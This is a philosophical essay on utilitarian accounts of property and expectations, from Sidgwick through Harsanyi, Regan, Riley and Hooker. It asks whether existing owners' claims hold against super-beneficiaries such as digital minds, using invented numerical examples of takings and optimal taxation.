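The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) asked how far such expectations can support a claim. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick (1907) examined whether ordinary people's moral opinions formed a consistent system, and found that their opinions on justice did not. What he called Conservative Justice consists in keeping laws and contracts and meeting "natural and normal expectations", while Ideal Justice consists in distributing benefits and burdens as they ought to be distributed, whatever people are used to. Reformers and conservatives can therefore both appeal to justice, and we cannot settle which of them is right by reflecting on the word.

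Sidgwick took the conservative side seriously. People choose a trade, a house or an investment on the assumption that the law will stay much as it is, and when it changes they feel wronged and ask for compensation. But such expectations extend to more and more people, growing weaker as they spread. If a government closes a dockyard, the dockers lose their jobs, the baker loses customers and the baker's landlord loses a tenant. Nobody can compensate them all, and Sidgwick knew of no principle for separating injustice from mere hardship.

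He also noticed that if justice were only a matter of meeting expectations, no old law could be unjust, since every old law has had time to create expectations. Yet people keep discovering that old laws are unjust, and he gave slavery as his example. He considered whether this sense of injustice might come from other expectations within the same society. That would explain objections to the custom of leaving everything to the eldest son, because the younger children grow up in the same luxury and come to expect a share. But nothing in the established order of a slave-holding society leads anyone to expect freedom for the slaves, so it can't explain why people come to see slavery as unjust.

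Custom creates what Sidgwick called "expectations which are not quite claims". A shopkeeper may count on a customer who has come every week for years, but the customer has promised nothing. If people must follow a bad custom for as long as others expect them to, the custom can never end, because someone has to break it first.

Sidgwick's own answer was utilitarian. He held that disappointing an expectation is always an evil, but that its size varies and we must sometimes accept it for the sake of a greater good. The evil is greater the more secure the person felt, and many times greater when everyone regards the expectation as normal and reasonable, because the shock then reaches all who hear of it. He thought that breaking a definite promise hardly ever does enough good to outweigh the harm. But a promise is less binding when circumstances have changed materially, because the expectations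 that breaking it would now disappoint are not the ones it first created.

Ownership of a field falls somewhere between a promise and a custom. The law determines who owns it today, but no legislature promises never to change the law. The point about changed circumstances might also weaken the claims of existing owners, who bought their land in a world without super-beneficiaries and never considered whether they would keep it after some arrived. That argument seems to me insufficient on its own, because people expect to keep their homes whatever happens, without first considering each possibility.

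### What it takes to settle a claim

The disputes over slaves and land conflated three questions: whether an expectation counts, how much it counts, and whether compensation for its loss settles the matter.

Suffield and George held that an expectation based on a wrong counts for nothing. A utilitarian has to count it, because the disappointment is real, but may still have good reason not to honour it. Sidgwick observed that a community suffers if people can rely on promises they obtained by fraud or force, since this encourages more fraud and force. By the same reasoning, a state that always buys out wrongful holdings makes them safer to acquire. This objection does not apply to owners who got their property innocently, under rules that everyone accepted.

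How much an expectation counts depends on how secure the owners and those who identify with them felt, what warning they had, and how many others would be alarmed. These factors don't increase with the newcomer's gain, so in Sidgwick's balancing, too, a large enough gain will usually outweigh the expectation.

Compensating owners can leave other people's claims unmet, as when Parliament compensated the slaveholders but not the slaves. Parliament could also raise the money from taxpayers across the nation, most of whose wealth had nothing to do with slaves. If existing owners hold nearly everything, there is no such third party to pay. Either the owners fund their own compensation and gain nothing as a group, or the newcomers pay out of what they later earn, like an apprentice in Jamaica saving to buy the rest of his own working week.

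## Harsanyi's model of rule utilitarianism, 1953 to 1985

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all counted an owner's disappointment among the harms of taking a particular holding. Harsanyi asked how much harm a rule allowing such takings does to the people who live under it. The rule harms everyone who owns anything, including the large majority who never lose their property.

Harsanyi spent seven months in a forced labour camp in wartime Hungary before escaping, according to Weymark (2013) in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*. He later had to resign from a university post in Budapest because of his anti-Marxist views, and ran the family pharmacy until he fled to Vienna in 1950. In 1994 he shared a Nobel Prize for his work in game theory, the study of rational choice when the outcome depends on other people's choices. In papers of 1953 and 1955, before he wrote about rules, he worked out what a moral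 judgement is.

### An equal chance of being anyone

A millionaire who favours capitalism because it made him rich is expressing a personal preference. Harsanyi thought that the millionaire would be making a moral judgement only if he compared capitalism with socialism as though he had the same chance of landing in every social position under each. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, reprinted the essay in which Harsanyi explains this idea, which he calls the equiprobability model. The chooser has to imagine having the tastes of each person as well as the income. In a society of n people he has one chance in n of being any of them, so if he is rational he will prefer the society in which his expected utility is highest:

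W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n.

This is the average of everyone's utility, which is why Harsanyi defines social utility as an average.

Nothing in this model favours existing owners. Suppose a society contains nine owners and one super-beneficiary, each with a utility of 10. A transfer would reduce each owner to 5 and raise the super-beneficiary to 100. The average would rise from 10 to 14.5, so Harsanyi's chooser would pick the transfer, accepting a nine-in-ten chance of being worse off for a one-in-ten chance of being far better off. The philosopher John Rawls later used a very similar imaginary choice to reach a different theory. His choosers follow the maximin rule, which means they pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In this example, they would reject the transfer. Harsanyi thought maximin was a highly irrational way to make decisions.

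His second argument, from 1955, does without the imaginary choice. It assumes that each person's preferences between risky options are consistent in the way that decision theory requires, and that the moral preferences of whoever is judging are consistent in the same way. It also assumes that an option is morally better if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why these assumptions lead to adding up utilities. In their example, Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. One coin toss gives them both the fruit they like or leaves them both with coconuts. Another gives one of them a favourite fruit and the other a coconut. Each person has an even chance of a favourite fruit in both cases, so neither minds which coin they toss, and the two gambles are equally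 good. If the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, then

½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(Ann only) + ½V(Bob only).

If the value of "neither" is set at zero, then V(both) = V(Ann only) + V(Bob only), so pleasing both people is worth the sum of pleasing each. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some critics deny that two gambles must be equally good whenever they are equally good for each person.

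Even if the argument works, it shows only that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, not how much more a super-beneficiary gains than an owner. Harsanyi also requires that everyone be treated equally, which makes the weights the same, but equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's utility is already measured in the same units.

People's gambling choices do not supply those units. Harsanyi considers a man who pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000. The man must care at least a thousand times as much about the win as about the $5, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit for a car. His choice shows how much the car matters to him compared with $5, but not compared with how much a car matters to someone else. Weymark reports a further objection by Sen, who argued in 1976 that utilities inferred from gambles do not measure welfare in the way utilitarians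 need.

### Comparing ourselves with beings unlike us

Harsanyi assumes that people's basic reactions are much alike, and he calls this assumption the similarity postulate. No observation can test it, since nobody has direct access to another person's feelings. Harsanyi compares it to the preference for simple hypotheses in science, which no observation can test either. He thinks it is arbitrary to suppose that two people who behave alike differ in some hidden way.

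He points out that we already use the postulate when we believe that other people feel anything at all, since a world in which everyone else was a mindless robot would look exactly like ours. He thinks it is illogical to grant that others enjoy a good dinner but refuse to suppose that they enjoy it about as much as we do.

This argument gives some reason to doubt that a digital mind would be a super-beneficiary through feeling things more intensely than humans do. If it behaves much as a human does, the natural presumption is that it enjoys the things it likes about as much as a human would. Harsanyi would call it arbitrary to claim that it secretly feels a thousand times more. But he also tells us to allow for observable differences, such as how much food people's bodies need. The digital minds in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration would get 120 times as much life as a human from the same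 energy, without feeling anything more strongly than we do. The similarity postulate is compatible with a very large gain of this kind, which comes from using less energy.

It is less clear that we may apply the postulate to digital minds at all. Harsanyi bases it on the "great basic similarity among different human beings" and on a common humanity. He says we should treat somebody who looks human as conscious until the evidence against it is overwhelming, but he offers no such presumption for a computer program that talks like a human. In Weymark's summary, Harsanyi assumed that well-being depends on a person's social and biological characteristics in the same way for everybody. A being without biological characteristics falls outside that assumption. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, had already accepted that the weights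 on people's utilities may rest on subjective value judgements, depending on how much we know about the people concerned, and we know very little about digital minds.

Harsanyi would not have accepted this ignorance as a reason to leave everything with the owners. When a family has one nut left at the end of a trip, he says, somebody has to decide who needs it most, and philosophical doubts about comparing utilities are no reason to let everyone go hungry. Anyone who gives newcomers nothing because their feelings can't be measured has in effect assumed that they would gain very little. Harsanyi instead weights each possible gain by its probability. If a newcomer has a one in ten chance of gaining 100 units from a holding and otherwise gains nothing, the expected gain is 10 units.

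### One strategy for all rule utilitarians

Harsanyi's account so far covers how to judge outcomes, and the decision model he published in 1977 covers how to choose between actions. A moral agent chooses a strategy, which assigns an action to every situation that might arise. If an agent cannot tell two situations apart, the strategy must assign them the same action.

Sowden (1983), in *The Theory of Rational Decision and the Foundations of Ethics*, restates the model formally. Suppose that a society contains n utilitarians and m other people, and that social utility depends on all their strategies:

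W(s₁, …, sₙ, sₙ₊₁, …, sₙ₊ₘ).

An act utilitarian chooses her own strategy to make W as large as possible and treats everyone else's strategies as fixed, including those of her fellow utilitarians. A rule utilitarian treats only the strategies of the m outsiders as fixed, because they may follow custom, religion or self-interest and he cannot expect them to do what utilitarianism requires. He chooses a single strategy for all n rule utilitarians, so that s₁ = s₂ = … = sₙ.

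Harsanyi illustrates the difference between act and rule utilitarianism with a vote. An important measure has 1,000 strong supporters, 800 people will vote against it, and voting is a minor nuisance. Each act-utilitarian supporter reasons that her vote will matter only if exactly 800 other supporters turn out. That is very unlikely, so she stays home. Most of the others do the same, and the measure fails. Rule-utilitarian supporters compare only two strategies, all voting or none voting, so they all vote and the measure passes. Harsanyi calls this advantage the coordination effect.

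He perhaps underestimates act utilitarianism here. Act utilitarians are supposed to maximise expected utility, so a small chance of casting the deciding vote should be enough to justify voting if the stakes are high. If the measure is worth 10,000 times the trouble of voting, a supporter should vote whenever she has more than one chance in 10,000 of deciding the result. Sowden also describes a version in which the measure needs all 1,000 votes. Act utilitarians will then all vote if each expects the others to vote, and all stay at home if each expects the others to stay at home, but act utilitarianism does not tell them which to expect.

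The rule utilitarians cast somewhat more votes than the 801 they needed. A better rule would have each supporter vote with a probability of 85 per cent. This would spare about 150 people the trouble of voting, and the chance of losing would be well under one in a thousand. Harsanyi leaves such randomised strategies out of this example, but they allow people to follow the same rule and still act differently.

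Property owners gain little from coordination, because one person can leave a neighbour's field alone whatever anybody else does. Harsanyi recognised that most promises can also be kept whatever others do. In a passage that Sowden quotes, he says that promising would raise the same moral problem even if nobody ever made a promise that required joint effort. His case for secure property therefore has to rest on expectations and incentives.

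### Why Harsanyi assumes that everyone knows the rule

In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, Harsanyi (1977) complained that philosophers had almost completely neglected expectation and incentive effects, which he thought made the main difference between act and rule utilitarianism.

An act utilitarian counts damage to trust as a reason against breaking a promise, but that damage arises only if people hear of the breach. A rule utilitarian also counts what Harsanyi calls the "noncausal logical implications" of a rule that permits such breaches. Anyone who knows the rule will put less trust in every promise to which the exception might apply, including promises that will be kept, and this can happen before anyone has broken a promise.

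For this to work, people have to know the rule. Harsanyi gives two reasons for assuming they do. The first, in *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, is that people can't comply with moral rules unless those rules are public, which is true under any moral theory. The second applies only to rule utilitarianism. Its correct code is the one that would produce the most social utility, so in principle anyone can work out what it contains. An official who adopts a convenient exception can't keep it secret, because everyone else can do the same calculation and find that the exception belongs in the code.

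Sowden objects that real people can't do this calculation. Suppose a sheriff could do the most good by convicting an innocent man, and knows that nobody else will ever find out or work out his rule. His rule then can't affect anyone's sense of security, and rule utilitarianism would require him to convict. This is a serious objection to relying on expectations to protect people from secret wrongs. It matters less for property, because people notice when they lose a house, and a legislature can hardly transfer land in secret.

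Harsanyi's test compares moral codes as if everyone already knew them, which creates a different problem for owners. Suppose the best code gives holdings to newcomers who would gain enormously from them. If everyone had always known this, no owner would have expected to keep a holding once such newcomers arrived, and the transfer would not cause what Bentham called the pain of disappointed expectation. Real owners do not expect to lose their holdings this way, and many would be horrified. The test leaves out the shock of changing from the rules people grew up with to better ones.

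### A test for takings

We can apply Harsanyi's question about promises to property by asking it about takings, meaning transfers of property without the owner's consent. The figures that follow are invented to show how the test works.

Suppose a society has 1,000 owners. Each year ten of them own something that a newcomer could make better use of, and each transfer would benefit the newcomer by 5 units more than it harmed the owner, including the owner's disappointment. If the code allows these takings, all 1,000 owners know that they might be next. They worry, and they save and build less, which makes each of them 0.1 units worse off a year. The yearly gain is 10 × 5 = 50 units and the yearly loss is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 units, so the rule fails the test even though each taking considered on its own would do good.

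An act-utilitarian official would still go ahead with all ten. If the owners already expect takings, they have lost most of their 100 units whatever the official does today, and sparing one owner would restore very little. The same reasoning holds for every official, so a society of act utilitarians could end up 50 units worse off each year.

If each taking did 50 units of net good instead of 5, the yearly gain would be 500 units and the rule would pass easily. It would break even at 10 units per taking. Suppose a holding is worth 1 unit to its owner. The best code would then protect the owner from any newcomer who would get less than 11 units from it, and would let the others take it. In Harsanyi's model, a super-beneficiary who gets 9,999 times as much from the holding as its owner could therefore take it, but a newcomer who gets nine times as much could not.

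The threshold depends on how fear varies with risk. In the example, each owner has a one in a hundred chance of losing a holding in any year, and insecurity makes each owner worse off by 0.1 units. Dividing 0.1 by one hundredth gives the threshold of 10. If there were only one taking a year, the risk would be one in a thousand. If the harm from insecurity also fell to a tenth, to 0.01, the threshold would still be 10, because there would be less fear but also less gain. But people may fear rare disasters out of proportion to the risk. If the harm fell only by half, to 0.05, the threshold would rise to 50. If people ignored a risk of one in a thousand, insecurity would not make them worse off, and the code should allow any taking that did more good than harm.

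One part of the harm from takings increases with what newcomers can gain. If the fear of takings leads owners to build fewer power stations, newcomers will have less electricity to use later. This gives a utilitarian a good reason to choose takings that discourage building as little as possible, but no reason to protect owners who would otherwise have kept all the electricity for themselves.

Harsanyi puts a similar limit on what morality demands of individuals. He agreed with Rawls that older versions of utilitarianism were too strict, since they would hardly let anyone read a novel while there were poor people to help. People value being free to make their own choices, and Harsanyi adds this value, V, to the social utility of whatever they choose. If giving a field away would produce W₁ and keeping it would produce W₂, the owner may keep it provided that

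W₂ + V ≥ W₁.

So an owner need not give up a holding to produce a gain smaller than V. But V reflects how much people value free choice and does not depend on how efficiently a newcomer turns resources into well-being, so a large enough gain will exceed it.

### Whether the two kinds of utilitarianism really differ

In the 1960s, the philosophers Richard Brandt and David Lyons argued that rule utilitarianism and act utilitarianism are equivalent. Sowden gives a version of the argument that he takes from J. L. Mackie and T. L. S. Sprigge. Suppose a rule forbids all takings, but one particular taking would do more good than harm. Some feature of that taking must explain why it does good when others do not. A rule that forbids all takings except those with this feature would do more good than the original rule, so a rule utilitarian should adopt it. By adding an exception for every such case,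 rule utilitarians would end up permitting whatever act utilitarians recommend.

Harsanyi called this thesis "definitely false". In the example above, the feature that makes a taking beneficial is a net gain of 5 units. An exception for takings with that feature would allow all ten each year and would frighten everyone who might be affected. The new rule does more harm than the old one, although each act it permits would do good on its own. Harsanyi thought the thesis failed even if we ignore expectations, because the two theories give different advice to voters.

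Sowden accepts that the theories are not strictly equivalent but argues that they agree in the cases that lead people to prefer rule utilitarianism. If convicting an innocent person would be beneficial in only one of every 100,000 cases a sheriff handles, everyone could know about the exception without being much alarmed. Rarity alone does not prove his point, because rare exceptions also bring rare gains. But most people ignore very small risks, so Sowden may well be right about the sheriff. His argument is much less relevant to owners in a world of super-beneficiaries, where newcomers could make better use of almost every holding and takings would be common.

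He also asks why a utilitarian should insist on one strategy for everybody if it would do more good for a few people to act differently. A randomised rule partly answers this objection, since every official could follow the same rule and permit one taking in a hundred.

Mackie himself thought that rule utilitarians could resist the argument if they meant rules that a society teaches, because such rules can have only a limited number of exceptions. Sowden replies that such rules would be rules of thumb, which act utilitarians also use. A court that had to estimate how much a digital mind would enjoy a field might well need a rule of thumb. That is a practical reason for simple property rights, but it would weaken if courts became better at making such estimates.

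### Regan's reply

Donald Regan, a philosopher and law professor at the University of Michigan, challenged Harsanyi's account of promising in *On Preferences and Promises* (1985). He was replying to an essay by Harsanyi in the same issue of the journal *Ethics*. Harsanyi had written there that common-sense morality lets people break a promise only in rare cases, when keeping it would cause extreme hardship or when breaking it would do very little harm to the person it was made to.

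Regan imagines two friends, Damon and Pythias, who agree on Friday to have lunch at a restaurant the following Monday. That day, Damon wakes up late with a moderate hangover. He tries to telephone Pythias, can't reach him, and goes back to bed. Regan thinks that Damon is justified, and that Pythias would agree. Since a hangover is not an extreme hardship, Harsanyi could excuse Damon only by saying that the harm to Pythias is very small. But if a wasted trip to a restaurant counts as a very small harm, people may break a great many promises, and justified exceptions are not rare after all. Regan concludes that common-sense promising is flexible, and that act utilitarians can best explain why, because they pay the most attention to circumstances.

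Harsanyi might reply that nobody could rely on people like Damon. Regan answers that Pythias needs to know only whether he should go to the restaurant himself, and a probability of 50 per cent or even somewhat less that Damon will come is probably enough for that. If meeting Damon would benefit Pythias as much as a wasted trip would harm him, he should go whenever Damon is more likely than not to come. Damon will usually have no hangover, so Pythias can rely on him in the sense that matters most. Regan admits that Pythias may look forward to lunch a little less than if Damon never broke a promise, but he thinks the benefits of flexibility are likely to outweigh this loss.

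It is puzzling why two act utilitarians should expect each other to come. Damon will go because he expects Pythias to be there, but Pythias will be there only because he expects Damon. Regan says two sets of expectations are possible, both perfectly rational for act utilitarians. If Damon and Pythias have made no agreement, neither expects the other and each eats wherever he likes. If they have made one, each thinks the other will probably come, which gives him a good reason to go. Whether a particular group can move from one set of expectations to the other by exchanging words is an empirical question, and Regan sees no logical reason why they couldn't.

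This is a good reply to the claim that act utilitarians can't make useful promises. But Pythias needs only even odds because he loses so little if the trip is wasted. An owner who plants trees may need much better odds. Suppose that planting a wood costs 80 units and that the timber will be worth 100 in today's terms when it is ready in thirty years. The owner should plant only if the chance of still owning the wood then is at least 80 per cent. A 2 per cent yearly risk of losing the wood leaves only a 55 per cent chance of keeping it for thirty years. Planting is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is below about 0.75 per cent. Harsanyi's claim that case-by-case exceptions discourage useful work is therefore much stronger for long investments than for promises to meet for lunch.

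Regan considers a similar case in commerce. A bank that lends Damon money does not know whether he is an act utilitarian or a strict keeper of promises. It relies on his need to protect his reputation, or on its ability to take him to court. Regan says that an act utilitarian can be bound by laws that allow fewer excuses than act utilitarianism would, and can in some contexts support them. Similarly, owners who plant trees depend mainly on the courts, and hardly at all on their neighbours' moral theories.

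A legislature deciding whether to allow takings also differs from Damon in his bedroom because its decision is public and affects every owner. The damage to their confidence is therefore a direct consequence of that one decision. In the example of the 1,000 owners, an act-utilitarian legislature would count all 100 units, as a rule utilitarian would. Harsanyi's distinction matters more for an official or a judge who decides one case at a time. It may also matter to a legislature after the owners have planted their trees. The trees will not disappear if the law changes, so an act utilitarian will consider only how the change affects people from now on. A rule utilitarian will still ask which rule it would have been best for everyone to know before they planted anything.

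Regan also objects that the model requires rule utilitarians to know who the other rule utilitarians are. Harsanyi tells them to choose the best common strategy for the people who follow his theory, given what everyone else will do, and the best strategy may depend on how many followers there are. Followers can't be recognized just by being kind and reasonable, because a kind and reasonable person may be an act utilitarian or follow a religious code. Each rule utilitarian first has to find out who the others are, and the others have to do the same. The full instruction is therefore something like "find out who else is following this instruction, and then choose the best strategy together", which refers to itself.

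In a 1980 book, Regan had shown that people could in principle follow such an instruction without circular reasoning. He admitted that this took him two very convoluted chapters. Harsanyi thought that the conditions Regan assumed were completely unreal, and that coordination problems of this kind were rare and unimportant. Regan believed that they arise whenever people vote, pay taxes or make an agreement, since each person still has to judge whether the others will do their part. He added that if outsiders learn what rule utilitarians believe partly by watching them, creating confidence is itself a coordination problem.

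This weakens what Harsanyi can promise to owners, whose security depends on officials they have never met. Suppose half the officials decide each case on its merits, and this makes owners as anxious as if all of them did. Rule utilitarian officials have to treat the others' behaviour as fixed. If they refuse to allow takings, they give up the gains without making anyone feel safer. Under their own theory, they would then have to allow every taking that did more good than harm, even if the newcomer gained only slightly more than the owner lost.

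## Property rights and their exceptions in rule utilitarianism, 1980 to 2008

Harsanyi argued that rights depend on commitment. In 1980 he described a rule utilitarian as someone who adopts a whole strategy and keeps to it, even when one of the actions it requires would not maximise social utility if considered alone. On this view, a farmer has no right to her field if officials with the power to take it reconsider every day whether she should keep it.

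### How far a right can bend

In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in 1982, Harsanyi conceded that earlier utilitarians had no convincing answer to critics who accused them of a "super-Machiavellistic morality" that would infringe any right for some narrow gain. He thought rule utilitarianism supplied the answer, because it allows people to violate rights only in "extreme emergencies". He still held this view in 1992, when he wrote that nobody may override a right merely because doing so would increase social utility "here and now", except possibly in very special cases where "fundamentally important interests of society are at stake". The political theorist Jonathan Riley quotes this wording in his essay in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), a collection on Harsanyi and Rawls edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark.

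Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and the mayor can save 500 houses by breaking an embankment and flooding one farmer's crops. If the code permits this, every farmer beside a river knows it might happen to them. But floods this bad come perhaps once a century, so the farmers will worry very little and plant much as before. This exception to property rights does a great deal of good and hardly disturbs anyone's expectations, so it belongs in the code.

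In a note to *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, Harsanyi accepted that there is a very strong case for helping groups that society had treated unjustly in the past, but he found it harder to say how far this help may come at the expense of people who bear no personal responsibility for the injustice. The same difficulty could arise for innocent owners if newcomers had already existed for years without being recognised.

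### Why stable rights are worth having

Harsanyi thought the main advantages of stable rights came from their effects on expectations and incentives, and he did not value such rights for their own sake. A widow who sleeps well because nobody can take her cottage benefits directly from her security. If that security also leads her to mend the roof, it is a means to a further benefit, a dry house. A right that nobody knew about would have neither effect, so Harsanyi would have no reason to want it in the moral code.

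In 1992 Harsanyi applied this reasoning to property. Strong property rights, he wrote, encourage work, saving, investment and enterprise, and give owners some financial security and some independence from other people's goodwill. He added that "widespread property ownership" makes a whole society more stable and more free. That last argument favours existing owners only while ownership is widespread. If newcomers without property came to outnumber the owners, and all existing holdings were left in place, most members of the society would own nothing and depend on other people's goodwill. Harsanyi's reasons for wanting people to have property would then support giving some to the newcomers.

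In support of this reading, Riley cites Harsanyi's admission that incentives and security matter because people care more about themselves, their families and their friends than about strangers. Saints who cared equally about everyone would work and save without owning the results. They would not mind if a poor borrower failed to repay them. The economist Ken Binmore, whom Riley quotes, imagines them giving the borrower even more money until an extra dollar was worth the same to everyone. Saints could therefore distribute everything by utilitarian calculation and do without property rights, whereas they would still want those rights if they were valuable in themselves.

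Harsanyi did attach a separate value to free choice, the V that allows someone to read a novel instead of helping the poor. He called it "procedural utility". In the 1992 version of his model, he allowed for it by making each person's utility depend both on what everybody does, s, and on the moral code itself, m:

u = u(s, m).

This value comes from having choices, not from owning any particular field. A state could take half of everyone's land and still preserve most of this value if it left people free to use the rest as they liked. Newcomers would presumably value free choice too, and a newcomer with no resources has very few choices.

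### Equality limited by incentives

According to an online abstract of *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice*, Harsanyi valued only one kind of equality in itself, the equal consideration of everyone's interests. He wanted more equal incomes because money adds less utility the more of it a person has. He therefore favoured moderate redistribution that left people with good reasons to be productive and to excel.

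Harsanyi criticised anyone who went much further in either direction. In his chapter of the volume by Fleurbaey and colleagues, he called it inhumane of Nozick to oppose all government programmes that tax people to relieve poverty. He also warned that Rawls's principle of absolute priority for the worst-off group would require very extensive redistribution, which might disrupt the economy and even start a civil war.

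Harsanyi recommended moderate redistribution for people who are roughly alike, and it is not obvious that the same advice would hold for a super-beneficiary. Suppose an owner produces one unit of output a year without any tax, and that output falls in step with the tax rate, so that a tax of 50 per cent halves it and a tax of 100 per cent ends it. All the revenue goes to a newcomer. At a tax rate of t, the owner keeps (1 − t)² and the newcomer receives t(1 − t). With the logarithmic utilities used earlier, and ignoring the value of the owner's leisure, the sum to maximise is

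2 ln(1 − t) + k[ln t + ln(1 − t)],

and the best tax rate is

t = k/(2 + 2k).

| How much more the newcomer benefits (k) | Owner's best share of a fixed resource | Best tax on output | Output the owner keeps | Output the newcomer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 10% | 45% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

However large k is, the best tax never rises above half, because a higher rate would leave the newcomer with less as well. In this example, a government that cared only about the worse-off of the two would also choose 50 per cent. Fleurbaey and colleagues make a similar point against Harsanyi's talk of civil war. They note that economists have often worked out the best taxes under Rawls's principle without reaching extreme results, because the need to preserve incentives protects the wealthy "better than an army".

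This is the most robust protection Harsanyi's theory gives owners, because a larger gain to the newcomer does not override it. But it covers only what depends on the owner's effort, so it protects part of a farmer's future harvests but not the land, which will still be there if she stops working. If newcomers can grow the crops without her, output no longer depends on her effort, and the division in the second column applies.

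Harsanyi also thought that people who perform valuable services deserve credit and suitable rewards as a matter of justice. Rawls had denied this because he thought talent and good character are largely due to luck. Harsanyi agreed that nobody deserves credit for native talent, but thought people do deserve it for developing a talent and using it for the common good. He added that excellence can't flourish where society regards rewards as mere bribes, so even his view of desert has a partly utilitarian basis. This view gives more support to someone who built a factory than to someone who inherited one. A newcomer who ran the factory well would earn the same credit.

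### Whether any right comes first

Harsanyi rejected giving one social value absolute priority over another. If the code gave property such priority, no gain to newcomers could justify a taking. He argued that absolute priority makes one value infinitely more important than the other, and that people almost never rank values this way when they have to choose. They trade some freedom for economic benefits, weigh the deterrence of crime against the fairness of trials, and balance the needs of gifted children against those of slow learners. He thought common sense would accept a very small loss of liberty in return for a large reduction in inequality.

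Harsanyi made one exception, giving moral duties priority over all non-moral considerations. He held that nobody should act immorally for any sum of money, or as a favour to a friend. This priority requires people to obey the moral code, but it doesn't settle whether the code protects someone's ownership of a particular field.

Riley thinks that Harsanyi's theory already gives rights more priority than Harsanyi acknowledged. In the 1992 model, people first choose a code together, as though each had an equal chance of being anyone. Each then pursues his or her own aims within that code, and nobody may break it, whether for selfish reasons or to do what looks like more good. The whole system of rights therefore has absolute priority over anything outside it. This priority may not protect owners, because the best code may favour somebody else. Riley says that if the code contains a duty to redistribute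 wealth to the needy that sometimes overrides private property, then the needy have a right to that wealth that is superior to the owner's.

He then argues that some rights should have absolute priority within the code as well. To make room for them, he changes the theory of rational choice on which Harsanyi relied. That theory includes an assumption called continuity. Given a best outcome, a worst outcome and one in between, the assumption is that there is some probability at which a person would be indifferent between having the middle outcome for certain and gambling on the other two. For example, the worst outcome might be losing one's freedom of conscience, the middle one life as it is, and the best one life as it is plus £1,000. Continuity then implies that the person would accept some chance of losing that freedom, perhaps one in ten billion, for the sake of £1,000.

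Riley sorts actions into kinds and applies continuity only within each kind. A rational person can then refuse to risk any amount of the higher kind of utility for any amount of the lower, whatever the odds. The code has two layers. Rights in the upper layer always override anything in the lower one, and everyone has a duty not to interfere with the conduct those rights protect. The lower layer contains mere liberties, such as the freedom to apply for a job that someone else also wants.

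The main right Riley puts in the upper layer is Mill's liberty to do as one pleases in purely self-regarding matters, roughly those that concern only oneself. He does not put property there, and he explicitly sets aside the question of how to distribute income and wealth fairly. Owning a field is hardly self-regarding, since it consists largely in keeping other people out. An argument that people need a room and some food before they can live as they please would secure a small minimum for everyone, including newcomers, but would not protect the rest of anybody's estate.

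Riley says in a footnote that Mill treated the feeling of security as a pleasure of a higher kind, which might give a defender of existing owners more help. If security of property belonged to that higher kind, no amount of lower pleasure for newcomers could outweigh it. Newcomers could still appeal to their own insecurity, which would be of the same kind as the owners', because utilities within a kind are added in the ordinary way.

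There is also a more practical reason to keep property out of the upper layer. Every land registry makes mistakes, and some people lose land because of them. If secure ownership had absolute priority over goods in the lower layer, a government could spend nothing on theatres or holidays as long as more money could still prevent any clerical errors. Nobody wants that much security. Riley leaves open whether his version of utilitarianism is more appealing than Harsanyi's, and says it still needs an account of which actions are infinitely more valuable than others, and why.

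### An exception and a new code

Suppose now that the river changes course for good and threatens the town every spring. In the original emergency, everyone agreed that farmers should normally keep their embankments and asked only whether to break the rule once. But the mayor cannot keep breaking the farmer's embankment every year and calling it an exception. The field has in effect become a flood channel, and the town needs to decide what the law should be for land beside this river. It might buy the field or move the town.

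The distinction between choosing a rule and following one is centuries old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) quotes the philosopher George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that the public good should guide us entirely when we frame general laws, but that in the ordinary moral actions of our lives we should follow the rule instead.

Harsanyi's safeguards apply to ordinary actions. His phrases "here and now", "immediate social utility" and "extreme emergencies" all describe situations in which someone is tempted to break a rule that is still the best one to have. The safeguards don't protect existing property if a different rule would be better. The best code depends on who exists, what they need and what they can do, so the arrival of super-beneficiaries may permanently change which code is best.

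An advocate for the newcomers would be wrong to call their arrival an emergency and invoke Harsanyi's exception, because Harsanyi can tolerate exceptions only while they are too rare to disturb people's expectations. An exception that covered nearly every holding for ever would disturb them as much as abolishing the rule. The advocate has to defend a different code, and count all the insecurity and lost investment it would cause. Owners would also be wrong to argue that the old rule must stand because there is no emergency, since a rule can become bad without one.

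Harsanyi would have had little sympathy for owners whose only argument was that the old rules were in force. In his essay in Sen and Williams, he praised the early utilitarians for defending reason against tradition and "vested interests", and for saying plainly when an existing institution failed the test of social utility. He noted that most people who grew up in slave-holding societies thought it obvious that slavery was right.

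Strictly speaking, Harsanyi's theory leaves no room for a new code. Since a strategy covers every possible situation, a complete code would have included a clause about super-beneficiaries long before any existed, and the clause would only take effect when they arrived. But nobody learned such a clause when they bought their homes. Riley is more realistic when he says that an optimal code would need rules for amending it "as circumstances change and knowledge improves", though owners can reasonably ask what those rules would be.

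### Hooker's new generations

Harsanyi's model compares codes as if everyone already knew them. Brad Hooker (not the Hooker cited earlier on dividing resources) published a version of the theory in 2000 that also counts the burden of teaching them. Driver (2002), in a review of *Ideal Code, Real World*, sets out Hooker's principle. An act is wrong if and only if the best code forbids it, and the best code is the one with the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere "in each new generation" internalise it. Internalising a code roughly means making it part of one's conscience. Value means well-being, with some extra weight for the worst off, and the calculation includes all the burdens of getting people to internalise the code.

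Hooker and Fletcher (2008), in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, explain that these costs include time, effort and psychological turmoil. The costs are higher for codes that are complicated or demand great sacrifices. They also recur, because each generation is born about as selfish as the last.

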